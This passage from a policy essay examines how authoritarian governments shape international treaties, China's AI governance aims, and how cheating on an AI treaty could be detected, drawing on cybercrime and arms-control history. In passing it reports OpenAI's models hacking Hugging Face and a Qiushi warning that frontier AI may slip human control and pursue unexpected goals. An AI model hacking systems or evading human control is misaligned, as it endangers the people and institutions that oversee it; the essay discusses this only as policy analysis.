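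The democracies that had lost the vote then joined the negotiations, which legitimised a process they had opposed but let them help draft the treaty. Algeria chaired the committee, and its vice-chairs included the United States, Japan, Estonia and Australia as well as Russia and China, according to a press release reposted by namib.online, *Press release on launching an ad hoc committee* (2021). The committee was to seek consensus but could vote if it found none. Russia also lost support by invading Ukraine in February 2022, just as the work was starting. An official said in OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals* that several countries strongly opposed a Russian clause on "rehabilitating Nazism" online because they expected Russia to use it against Ukraine.

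Russia wanted the treaty to cover incitement to subversion, "extremist" activities and the use of digital data to mislead people. The final list of offences leaves these out and consists mostly of hacking, fraud and sexual abuse or exploitation online. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the Budapest Convention's committee, wrote in Just Security in October 2025 that the core provisions were copied from Budapest. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a text on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh also describes Budapest's main norms as "reproduced or improved" in the UN treaty.

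The voting rules protected these gains in the last hours. Iran demanded votes on removing several safeguards, including a clause that forbids interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights. Iran needed two-thirds of the votes and fell far short. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* reports that 23 countries voted to delete the clause, 102 to keep it, and 26 abstained. Russia and India supported Iran. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024.

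### What Russia gained from it

Russia got some of what it wanted. The treaty lets governments request electronic evidence about any "serious crime". The final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), defines this as an offence with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. Each country therefore decides which acts count through its own laws. A government could make insulting its president punishable by four years in prison and then ask foreign police for a critic's messages.

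Authoritarian governments were not solely responsible for the treaty's terms. Walker and Oliveira (2024) report in *The Final Call*, a UK government-funded brief on the negotiations, that most governments accepted the wide scope from early on. Canada and New Zealand led an attempt to narrow it but found too little support. Police in democracies also want evidence from abroad, and the wording that lets authorities compel companies to hand over data came from the Budapest Convention.

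The safeguards allow a state to refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for reasons such as their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. But they don't require it to refuse, so two authoritarian governments can still exchange evidence about dissidents if both are willing. The digital rights group EFF objects that most of the investigative powers are mandatory, while each state has discretion over how it applies the safeguards. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised the treaty's broad scope and weak protections shortly before negotiators agreed the text.

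*The Hanoi Convention* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, goes further and describes the treaty as Russia's blueprint for an authoritarian internet. It suggests that parties need to respect human rights only as far as sovereignty allows, which conflates two separate articles. Article 5 requires parties to respect one another's sovereignty, while Article 6 requires them to act consistently with "their obligations" under human rights law. The weakness of Article 6 is that those obligations differ between countries. China, for instance, has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Walker and Oliveira would have liked the article to name.

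FDD is more persuasive about diplomacy. It says Russia and China used meetings of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation to encourage governments to sign. It also quotes American officials explaining why they didn't abandon the final text: "It would be unheard of for us to pull out of consensus". They had spent years improving the treaty and found it hard to reject the result. Pavlova and colleagues attribute the sudden agreement at the end more to exhaustion than to shared views.

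By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, but only three had ratified it, out of the 40 needed to bring it into force (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). In May, Pavlova and colleagues had described its momentum as slowing and listed major economies that had held back. Four of those, Germany, Canada, India and Indonesia, have since signed (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The treaty has more support than it appeared to have in the spring, although signing does not yet bind a country to its main obligations.

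The three states that have ratified the UN cybercrime treaty, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, are all authoritarian. Each has rejected the treaty's dispute procedure, under which cases can go to the International Court of Justice. Qatar has also exempted itself from the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, according to reservations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Governments can help negotiate a treaty and win credit for joining it, yet still opt out of the parts they dislike.

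The United States has not signed, so it has no duty to answer requests under the treaty. Its absence also makes joining less useful for everyone else, because most of the electronic evidence investigators need is in the United States and a handful of other Western-aligned countries, according to Pavlova and colleagues. The countries this treaty cannot do without are therefore mostly democracies. But if the United States stays out, it will have no vote in the conference that oversees the treaty. American funding for training foreign investigators has also shrunk, and Russia and China could offer that training instead.

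Russia also secured another round of talks. The General Assembly ordered work on a protocol that could add more crimes to the treaty, with a first session in Vienna in January 2027 and a second in New York in 2028, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*. Russia has again proposed covering extremism and offences involving historical content, and has added criminal uses of AI. China wants to outlaw deliberately spreading false information with AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes both countries' proposals, as well as calls for restraint from the EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand. Governments have not yet agreed on how far outside groups may take part in the conference that will oversee the original treaty.

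So far, Russia has been much better at starting negotiations than at controlling their results. The democracies kept Russia's list of political crimes out of the treaty, but they stopped insisting that the Budapest Convention was enough and accepted broad evidence sharing with weak oversight. The protocol could still make the terms worse.

### Telecommunications and facial recognition

In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the ITU's 1988 telecommunications treaty. Many wanted to extend it to the internet. Leaked proposals would have encouraged surveillance and censorship, according to Global Voices (2012). Russia, China and several Arab states supported a plan for greater government control over internet names and addresses, but withdrew it before the conference ended.

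The ITU normally works by consensus, but this time the talks broke down and delegates voted. *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), by the digital rights group Access Now, reports that the proposals most threatening to an open internet did not survive. The group still worried that some remaining provisions could legitimise more government authority over the internet. The new text had articles on network security and spam, and the United States feared that governments would use the spam article to justify regulating content.

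Eighty-nine countries signed and 55 did not. Those that refused could keep following the 1988 rules, so the conference left two sets of regulations in force, as Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* pointed out at the time. Having two sets was untidy, but phone calls still went through. Democracies avoided terms they disliked and lost the chance of a single global agreement, but this did them very little harm.

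Technical standards attract less attention than treaties. *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* (Gross, Murgia and Yang, 2019) reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. ITU standards are voluntary, but developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy. Companies can take part in the meetings, and those that regularly bring detailed drafts have an advantage over rights groups that lack the money or expertise to follow every committee.

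A proposal has to be adopted before it becomes a standard, though, and even then a facial recognition standard only makes cameras of a certain design easier to buy and sell. It doesn't force any government to install them. The Chinese firms also had a commercial motive, since a standard that matches a company's existing products saves it money. The case is better evidence that persistent participants with technical staff can shape the details of a rule than that Beijing can impose surveillance through the UN. Such details would matter in an AI treaty that relied on technical bodies to define how inspectors count compute or test a model.

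### Treaties that democracies mostly wrote

By contrast, a group made up mainly of democracies wrote the Budapest Convention and invited other countries to join later. The convention had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). At least thirteen had joined since December 2023, including Cameroon and Rwanda, which had both voted for Russia's resolution in 2019. Pavlova and colleagues think the UN negotiations encouraged this growth, because joining the Budapest Convention no longer seemed like taking the West's side against a UN treaty.

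A treaty that starts with like-minded countries can therefore still spread. But Russia, which Seger calls the largest single source of cybercrime, never joined the Budapest Convention, and neither did China. The convention helps police in member countries work together, but it can't do much about criminals whom a non-member government protects.

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated its AI convention with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and opened it for signature in September 2024. Neither China nor Russia, which the Council had expelled in 2022, took part. The text still has large gaps. It exempts activities that protect national security, and it lets each government decide whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks by other means.

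Democracies asked for those gaps. The United States was among the governments that pressed for a softer approach to companies, and Bertuzzi (2023), in *US obtains exclusion of NGOs from drafting AI treaty*, reported that it also got campaign groups excluded from the drafting sessions. Three years later, Western governments were defending the right of similar groups to attend meetings about the cybercrime treaty. Excluding authoritarian states from negotiations makes some bad terms less likely, but democratic governments also want to protect their spies and companies, and may want to negotiate in private.

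### Research on autocracies in international organisations

Political scientists have also studied these tactics beyond the internet. Tom Ginsburg's *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020) argues that authoritarian governments increasingly use international law to help them stay in power, rather than merely resisting it. They emphasise non-interference and cooperate across borders against people they regard as security threats. Ginsburg's argument fits the 2009 agreement on information security well, but it fits the cybercrime treaty only partly, because so many of Russia's proposals failed.

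Maria Debre's *The Dark Side of Regionalism* (2021) finds that autocracies tend to last longer when they belong to regional organisations dominated by other autocracies. These organisations can give rulers money, information and a show of legitimacy. The finding does not transfer directly to a global AI treaty, because a treaty with democratic members would be a different sort of body and because stable autocracies may be more likely to form regional organisations in the first place. It is still a reason to be careful about which governments would dominate any regional offices or inspection teams.

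Powerful states also appear to reward support in the UN. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues found in *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018) that African countries that more often voted with China received more Chinese aid. The votes may have earned the aid, or China may have favoured governments that already agreed with it. Democracies do this too. Kuziemko and Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) estimated that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while it held one of the council's temporary seats. An AI treaty that gave every country an equal vote would give both China and the United States a reason to buy votes.

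### How closely would a US-China deal resemble these cases?

If a treaty began as an agreement between the United States and China, several of these routes would be unavailable at first. Neither country could assemble a majority against the other, and both have enough lawyers and engineers to write a complete draft. China's influence would come almost entirely from being indispensable to the agreement, so the bargaining example is a better guide than the cybercrime votes.

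A negotiation between only Washington and Beijing wouldn't necessarily be safer for democracies. A large coalition kept the political crimes Russia proposed out of the UN cybercrime treaty, and from 2022 the Council of Europe helped keep the text consistent with the Budapest Convention. In a two-party negotiation, the other governments would be excluded. Protections for free expression would depend on whether the American president considered them worth a concession elsewhere, and European or Japanese officials might see the terms only after Washington and Beijing had settled them.

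Authoritarian governments could use the UN routes again if the treaty grew to include every country, as MIRI's researchers intend. New members would want votes, jobs in the secretariat and a say over inspections. An AI treaty would also need frequent revision to keep its compute threshold up to date. Russia had to fight for a second chance to widen the cybercrime treaty, but if an AI treaty were reviewed annually, every government could seek changes at each review.

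Some terms are harder to manipulate than others. A limit of 10^24 FLOP means the same thing in China and the United States, even if people argue about how to count it. A ban on AI that threatens "security" would let each government define the word for itself, much as the cybercrime treaty lets each country decide which crimes are serious. A treaty on training compute would also mainly restrict governments and large developers, whereas the cybercrime treaty helps governments investigate individuals. The most obvious dangers of a compute treaty to dissidents would come from the powers governments gained to enforce it.

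Refusing to sign an AI treaty would protect democracies less than refusing to sign did in Dubai in 2012. The countries that refused then still had a working telephone treaty and an internet they liked. If the United States rejected a bad AI treaty, it would return to competing with China to build more capable systems. Someone who expects that competition to end in disaster has reason to accept terms that would have been absurd to accept in Dubai, and Chinese negotiators who knew this could ask for them.

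## What do China and other authoritarian governments want from AI rules?

Chinese negotiators in a strong position could demand tighter safety rules, access to more advanced chips or more freedom to censor. Outsiders can't see which of these China's leaders want most, but they can read the government's proposals, look at what the Chinese Communist Party lets its journals print, and watch how officials treat Chinese developers. Because the Party controls most of the press, published material is better evidence of what leaders find acceptable than of what they privately believe.

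### China's official proposals

China set out its basic position in October 2023 in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a short, non-binding list of principles. On sovereignty, the ministry wants companies that offer AI products abroad to strictly obey local laws. It opposes using AI to spread disinformation, manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Many democracies also object to foreign disinformation, but a government could also use this wording to justify blocking a foreign chatbot that accurately describes the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

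The principles on development and access are aimed mainly at the United States. The ministry wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The latter phrase plainly covers the restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China that the American government had introduced a year earlier.

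On safety, the ministry calls for tests that depend on how risky a system is, and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It also wants AI to always remain under human control and supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. An advocate of the conditional treaty described earlier could accept most of this.

Other principles would be hard to fit into a treaty that limited frontier AI. The ministry wants developers to share AI technology on open-source terms, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. It also wants decisions by consensus, which could let any government veto a lower compute threshold. A threshold that applied to everyone might satisfy the demand for equal rights, but Chinese officials could object that it would preserve an American lead.

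China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, is more practical. Its thirteen points cover matters such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and training for developing countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, emergency procedures and shared information about threats. The plan repeats the commitment to sovereignty and treats the UN as the main channel for cooperation.

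Neither document proposes a compute threshold, inspections of data centres, penalties for governments that break the rules, or a slowdown in AI development. Both leave out free expression, though the 2023 initiative lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. The initiative also opposes the illegal collection of personal data, but a government that writes its own surveillance laws can collect a great deal of data legally.

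China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the idea failed to win formal approval that year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it, with headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The announcement gives no date for the agreement to take effect. It also mentions no limits on what members may build, so on this description, the agreement is not the kind of treaty that safety researchers have drafted.

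The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, but also Brazil, so the countries China has attracted are not all autocracies. China also offers things that poorer countries want. According to *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and plans to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries. Such help may do a lot of good as well as win China votes.

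The new organisation is partly at odds with China's preference for the UN. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, reports that it is outside the UN system and reflects Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and the organisation could cooperate with the UN. But it also gives China a permanent staff nearby, in Shanghai, and a second place to pursue its proposals if UN talks go badly.

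### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, published an article that went well beyond these official proposals. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, these systems might develop goals at odds with what people expected, which could even threaten human survival.

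This is close to the argument that MIRI's researchers make for a halt, but it takes up one sentence of a long article, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing says that no country can manage these dangers alone, then recommends that governments start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on floods might build some trust, but it would do nothing directly about an intelligence explosion. Qing also calls for room for industry to experiment and for safety limits that nobody may cross, but doesn't specify any limits.

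Much of the rest also appears in the official proposals. Qing defends each country's right to choose how it regulates AI and criticises "individual countries" for imposing export controls and forming small clubs that bypass the UN. Qing says this has damaged trust between the major powers and delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

Readers disagree about how significant the warning is. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the warning may reflect only the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese readers also think the term translated as "intelligence explosion" means a looser "intelligence burst", but this makes little difference here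 because the same sentence refers to unexpected goals and a threat to human survival.

In July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website carried Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people would completely lose control, along with the doubts of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Zhong accepted that the risk was real but insisted that the answer was better governance, not a refusal to develop AI. Zhong also blamed the incident on America's lax approach to safety. By November, the threat to human survival had appeared in the printed journal as part of the writer's own argument, rather than as other people's opinions on the website.

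The wording was probably deliberate, since the website reran the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version of the article. But in June another Party periodical, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, had published a very different view. In its set of essays *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool with no independent consciousness and treated panic about machines replacing people as a confusion that could lead to strategic mistakes. The Party seems to permit serious discussion of extinction in its most authoritative journal without having adopted a single official view of the risk.

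Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and a more senior figure, has emphasised different dangers. In September he wrote an essay about six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) adds that he feared hostile uses of AI would endanger "ideological security". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) that his essay put social instability first and did not mention human extinction. An intelligence chief would naturally concentrate on propaganda and hacking, so the omission is only weak evidence of what the rest of the government believes.

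### Chinese companies and researchers

Some Chinese company leaders are openly pursuing the kind of progress that *Qiushi* described as dangerous. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but don't believe in superintelligence. If so, their leaders might see self-improvement as a way to save researchers' time and not worry much about where it could lead.

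According to a piece from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), have both emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment when discussing human-level AI. Yet Zhipu also plans to build a model that trains itself. American companies have a similar mixture of views, and public statements about safety don't show whether a company in either country would accept a limit that cost it money.

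Some of China's best-known scientists have gone further. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in Beijing to propose "red lines" for AI, including one that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In February 2026, the state-run newspaper China Daily published an interview, *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*, in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety should be the top priority. The newspaper added that the views did not necessarily represent its own, but its editors were evidently free to print an argument for slowing down.

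### A survey of students

Public opinion has less influence on policy in China than in a democracy, but it can show how much resistance a slowdown might face. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), published in China Brief by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reports the views of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, surveyed between 18 and 20 April 2024. Of these students, 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, 35% supported it and 21% were neutral or unsure.

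American adults had been more favourable to a pause a year earlier, with 51% to 61% supporting some form of it in polls cited by China Brief. The comparison is rough because the Chinese survey covered students at the country's top two universities, while the American polls covered the general public. A separate Chinese survey, by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, found that 27% of respondents supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, while about 6% wanted to pause research on all large models.

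The students' opposition seems to have come mainly from optimism about AI. Eighty percent thought it would do more good than harm, and only 17% agreed that it could eventually threaten humanity. Yet 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 85% wanted their government to regulate it. The researchers warn that those last two answers match official preferences and that respondents may not have felt free to disagree, particularly because they gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment. The survey is also more than two years old and predates the Hugging Face incident and the warning in *Qiushi*, so it is poor evidence of how the same students would answer today.

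### Two explanations of China's aims

One explanation is that China's leaders want safety rules because they fear losing control themselves. The Party has spent decades making sure that no company, church or army faction can challenge it, and a powerful AI system that ignored instructions would threaten its control in a new way. On this view, Chen's concern for the regime and Qing's concern for humanity both give China reasons to want controllable AI. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

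Sceptics think China would use AI rules to gain an advantage by slowing the United States, weakening the export controls on chips and making censorship look like a normal part of AI safety. The evidence is stronger for some of these aims than for others.

The strongest evidence is for the aim of loosening chip controls. Objections to the controls recur in Chinese statements from 2023 to 2026, and Chinese developers badly need the chips. Yang concedes that China still relies on others for high-end training chips. There is also good evidence for the censorship aim. The 2023 initiative includes language about social order, and China later made a proposal on false information in the UN cybercrime talks.

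There is much less evidence that China is trying to use safety rules to slow its rival. A government with that plan would probably call for a pause and then look for ways around it. But Beijing has dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering", Thorbecke reported in a column for The Straits Times (2026). In a second column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), she added that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to hold China back. So some people in each country suspect that the other's interest in safety is a trick. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) feared that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

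Chinese leaders might sincerely fear an uncontrollable AI system and still want Nvidia's best chips, just as American officials can worry about AI while hoping to stay ahead. For a treaty, it matters most which aim Chinese leaders would give up if they could not have both.

### What would help to tell them apart

Chinese officials can easily say they worry about AI safety, so decisions that hurt China's own developers would be better evidence. If officials stopped Zhipu from training a model without human involvement, and asked for nothing in return, that would suggest they really fear losing control of AI. New restrictions on publishing the weights of the most capable Chinese models would suggest the same, because open models have brought Chinese companies many foreign users, and the government would be giving up some of the influence that comes with them.

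China's conduct in its regular AI dialogue with the United States could also show what its officials want. If they mainly feared accidents, they would want to exchange methods for testing models early in the talks, and would report serious incidents at Chinese companies even when the reports embarrassed them. If they wanted chips above all, they might refuse to discuss testing until Washington relaxed its export controls. If they demanded rules about politically harmful content, that would suggest they wanted to legitimise censorship, especially if they delayed an agreement on loss of control to get those rules.

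The most obvious test would be for Washington to offer a slowdown that bound both countries but left the export controls in place. If China accepted both the slowdown and serious verification, that would be strong evidence that its leaders were afraid. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because frightened leaders might still reject a deal they thought would make China permanently dependent on the United States. American negotiators could learn more by offering several packages, some with more chips and looser inspections and others with fewer chips and stricter limits on both sides, and seeing which the Chinese preferred.

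A government's priorities can change after an accident, a technical breakthrough or a change of leader, so even an accurate judgement of them in 2026 might be out of date by the time a treaty is ready to sign.

### Russia and the Gulf states

Other authoritarian governments are in very different positions. Russia has no AI developer close to the frontier, so a limit on the largest training runs would have little direct effect on it. It has more to lose from rules on weapons. In November 2023, Russia voted against a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, which a UN General Assembly committee passed by 164 votes to 5. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) abstained. The resolution did not concern superintelligence, but Russia's vote suggests that it would resist a treaty that covered military uses of AI. Russia has also joined the organisation in Shanghai and,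 as its proposals on cybercrime show, wants international support for policing political speech.

The rulers of Saudi Arabia and the UAE want to use their money and energy to build data centres. They need American chips to do this, so they have reason to stay on good terms with Washington. A headline on MITSMR Middle East's website refers to a relaxation of chip curbs for the UAE after its support in the Iran conflict. China wants a general end to export controls, which would make such privileged access less valuable. Gulf governments might accept a treaty that placed some of the world's monitored computing in their countries, and oppose one that left their new data centres idle.

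Because of these differences, authoritarian governments are unlikely to negotiate over AI as a single bloc. Those that agree on sovereignty and the control of information may still compete for chips, investment and military advantage. Russia might welcome a halt that held back both the United States and China, while the Gulf states could lose billions of dollars under the same agreement.

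## Would an authoritarian government keep its promises, and could others tell?

An authoritarian government might accept strict limits on AI and then break them in secret. McBride and Thierer predict that "global AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal nations". People who fear advanced AI often make a narrower argument, that authoritarian rulers can hide violations more easily than elected ones, whether or not they are less honest. If an American president ordered a secret training run, journalists might hear about it, Congress could ask where the money had gone, and an engineer who spoke up could turn to an independent court. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and most of the press. The same limit could therefore restrain the United States more than China, even if both governments were equally tempted to cheat.

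Democracies can keep large secrets too. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans first heard of it after the bombing of Hiroshima, although Soviet spies already knew a good deal. But a government that can imprison reporters and threaten a defector's family can probably keep secrets more easily.

### When cheating pays

A government that thinks only of its own advantage will compare what it would gain by cheating with what it would lose if caught. If p is the chance that others catch it in time to respond, cheating pays when

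(1 − p) × gain > p × penalty

Suppose a government would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught, both relative to what it would get by keeping its promise. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 25%, so even fairly poor monitoring could be enough to deter it. But if the other parties had a 40% chance of catching the United States and a 15% chance of catching China, the treaty would deter only the United States.

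The chance of detection grows with time. If inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 10% chance of finding a secret project in any given month, they have about a 72% chance of finding it within a year (1 − 0.9^12). They have a 19% chance over two months and 27% over three, so in this example cheating is no longer worth the risk if the work takes three months instead of two. This calculation assumes the chance stays at 10% every month. In practice, a project that survives the first few searches is probably well hidden, so later searches would add less to the chance of detection.

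Rulers would also be harder to deter if they expected a larger gain. If they thought a secret superintelligence would give them lasting dominance, they might put the gain at 300 instead of 10. The same penalty would then deter them only if the chance of detection were above 91%, which would take nearly two years to reach at 10% a month. But in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's draft treaty, Scher (2025) pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders and everyone else. Rulers who believed this would see little to gain from a secret project. If China's leaders really fear losing control of AI, a treaty would need less monitoring to deter them.

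Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out a fuller version of this calculation for a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In one example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to the follower, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1. The follower therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if the leader finds out and resumes development. By the condition above, to make cheating unattractive, the leader needs about a 32% chance of finding out in time. At that level, a follower that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

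Gan also assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause could reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months, but one that started two years later could do so in less than six. Inspectors would have to work more quickly as the pause went on, which costs more, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. It would stay worthwhile for about 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but there would be no agreement at all if monitoring cost twice as much.

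The model's payoffs and costs are invented, and it treats even a temporary lead as decisive, so the number of months is not a literal forecast. The problem is still real, especially for Plan A, which would let computing power grow and, as Gan describes it, pause frontier development for five years. The problem would be smaller under MIRI's halt because governments would put the chips in monitored facilities and control the production of new ones.

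### What else inspectors might learn

Cheating would be very hard if inspectors could go anywhere at any time, but governments rarely allow this. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason countries spend so much on weapons they could agree not to build. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side could use what it learned to attack or to win an arms race. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides won't make a deal, even when both would be better off with one. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing useful beyond whether each side was complying, the two sides could always find an acceptable deal and would never need perfect monitoring.

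Iraq shows that a government may refuse inspections because it fears the inspectors, not only because it is cheating. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office protected him personally, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. When he obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

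Democracies have also feared what inspections would reveal. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have shown how poorly prepared its forces were. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, but officials in Washington eventually decided they could not accept the same inspections of American sites. The two sides later settled for narrower access. At one type of factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the building was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

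Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse in closed countries, where inspectors have more to discover, and for technologies that are small or look civilian. An AI treaty with China would have both problems. A data centre might run military programs alongside ordinary chatbots, and the weights of a leading model are valuable and easy to copy. McBride and Thierer think that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, and that companies and governments are very unlikely to grant it. This is a serious objection to the conditional treaty, which depends on testing models. It is a weaker objection to a limit on compute, because an inspector can count chips without reading any code.

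An independent inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a country was complying and keeping everything else confidential. But both sides would have to believe that it would report violations honestly and that no spy agency had infiltrated it. Chinese officials would have reason to ask about infiltration, because the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence in the 1990s.

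### The record on weapons treaties

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong example for sceptics. Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union took it out. Leitenberg told Congress in written testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. In 1989 one of its laboratory directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

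The programme continued after it was discovered. British and American leaders and officials raised it with Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to shut it down, but he left the military officials who ran it in their posts. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified. Similarly, a future Chinese leader who signed an AI treaty sincerely might not be able to make his security services comply, or know whether they had.

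The Soviet Union also had reason to suspect the United States. Until 1971, American agencies used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that this did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. Still, rulers used to keeping secrets may readily believe such reports and decide that complying would be foolish.

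The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987 with the compromise on inspections, had a better start. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, and in 2017 an American official confirmed that Russia had begun to deploy it. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* reports that Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear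 Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

Five years passed between the first public accusation and the end of the treaty. A secret AI project might need much less time. In an annual report on compliance, the State Department (2020) explained that judgements about compliance are slow because many depend on secret intelligence or on how to interpret a rule, and because some states hide their activities with great skill.

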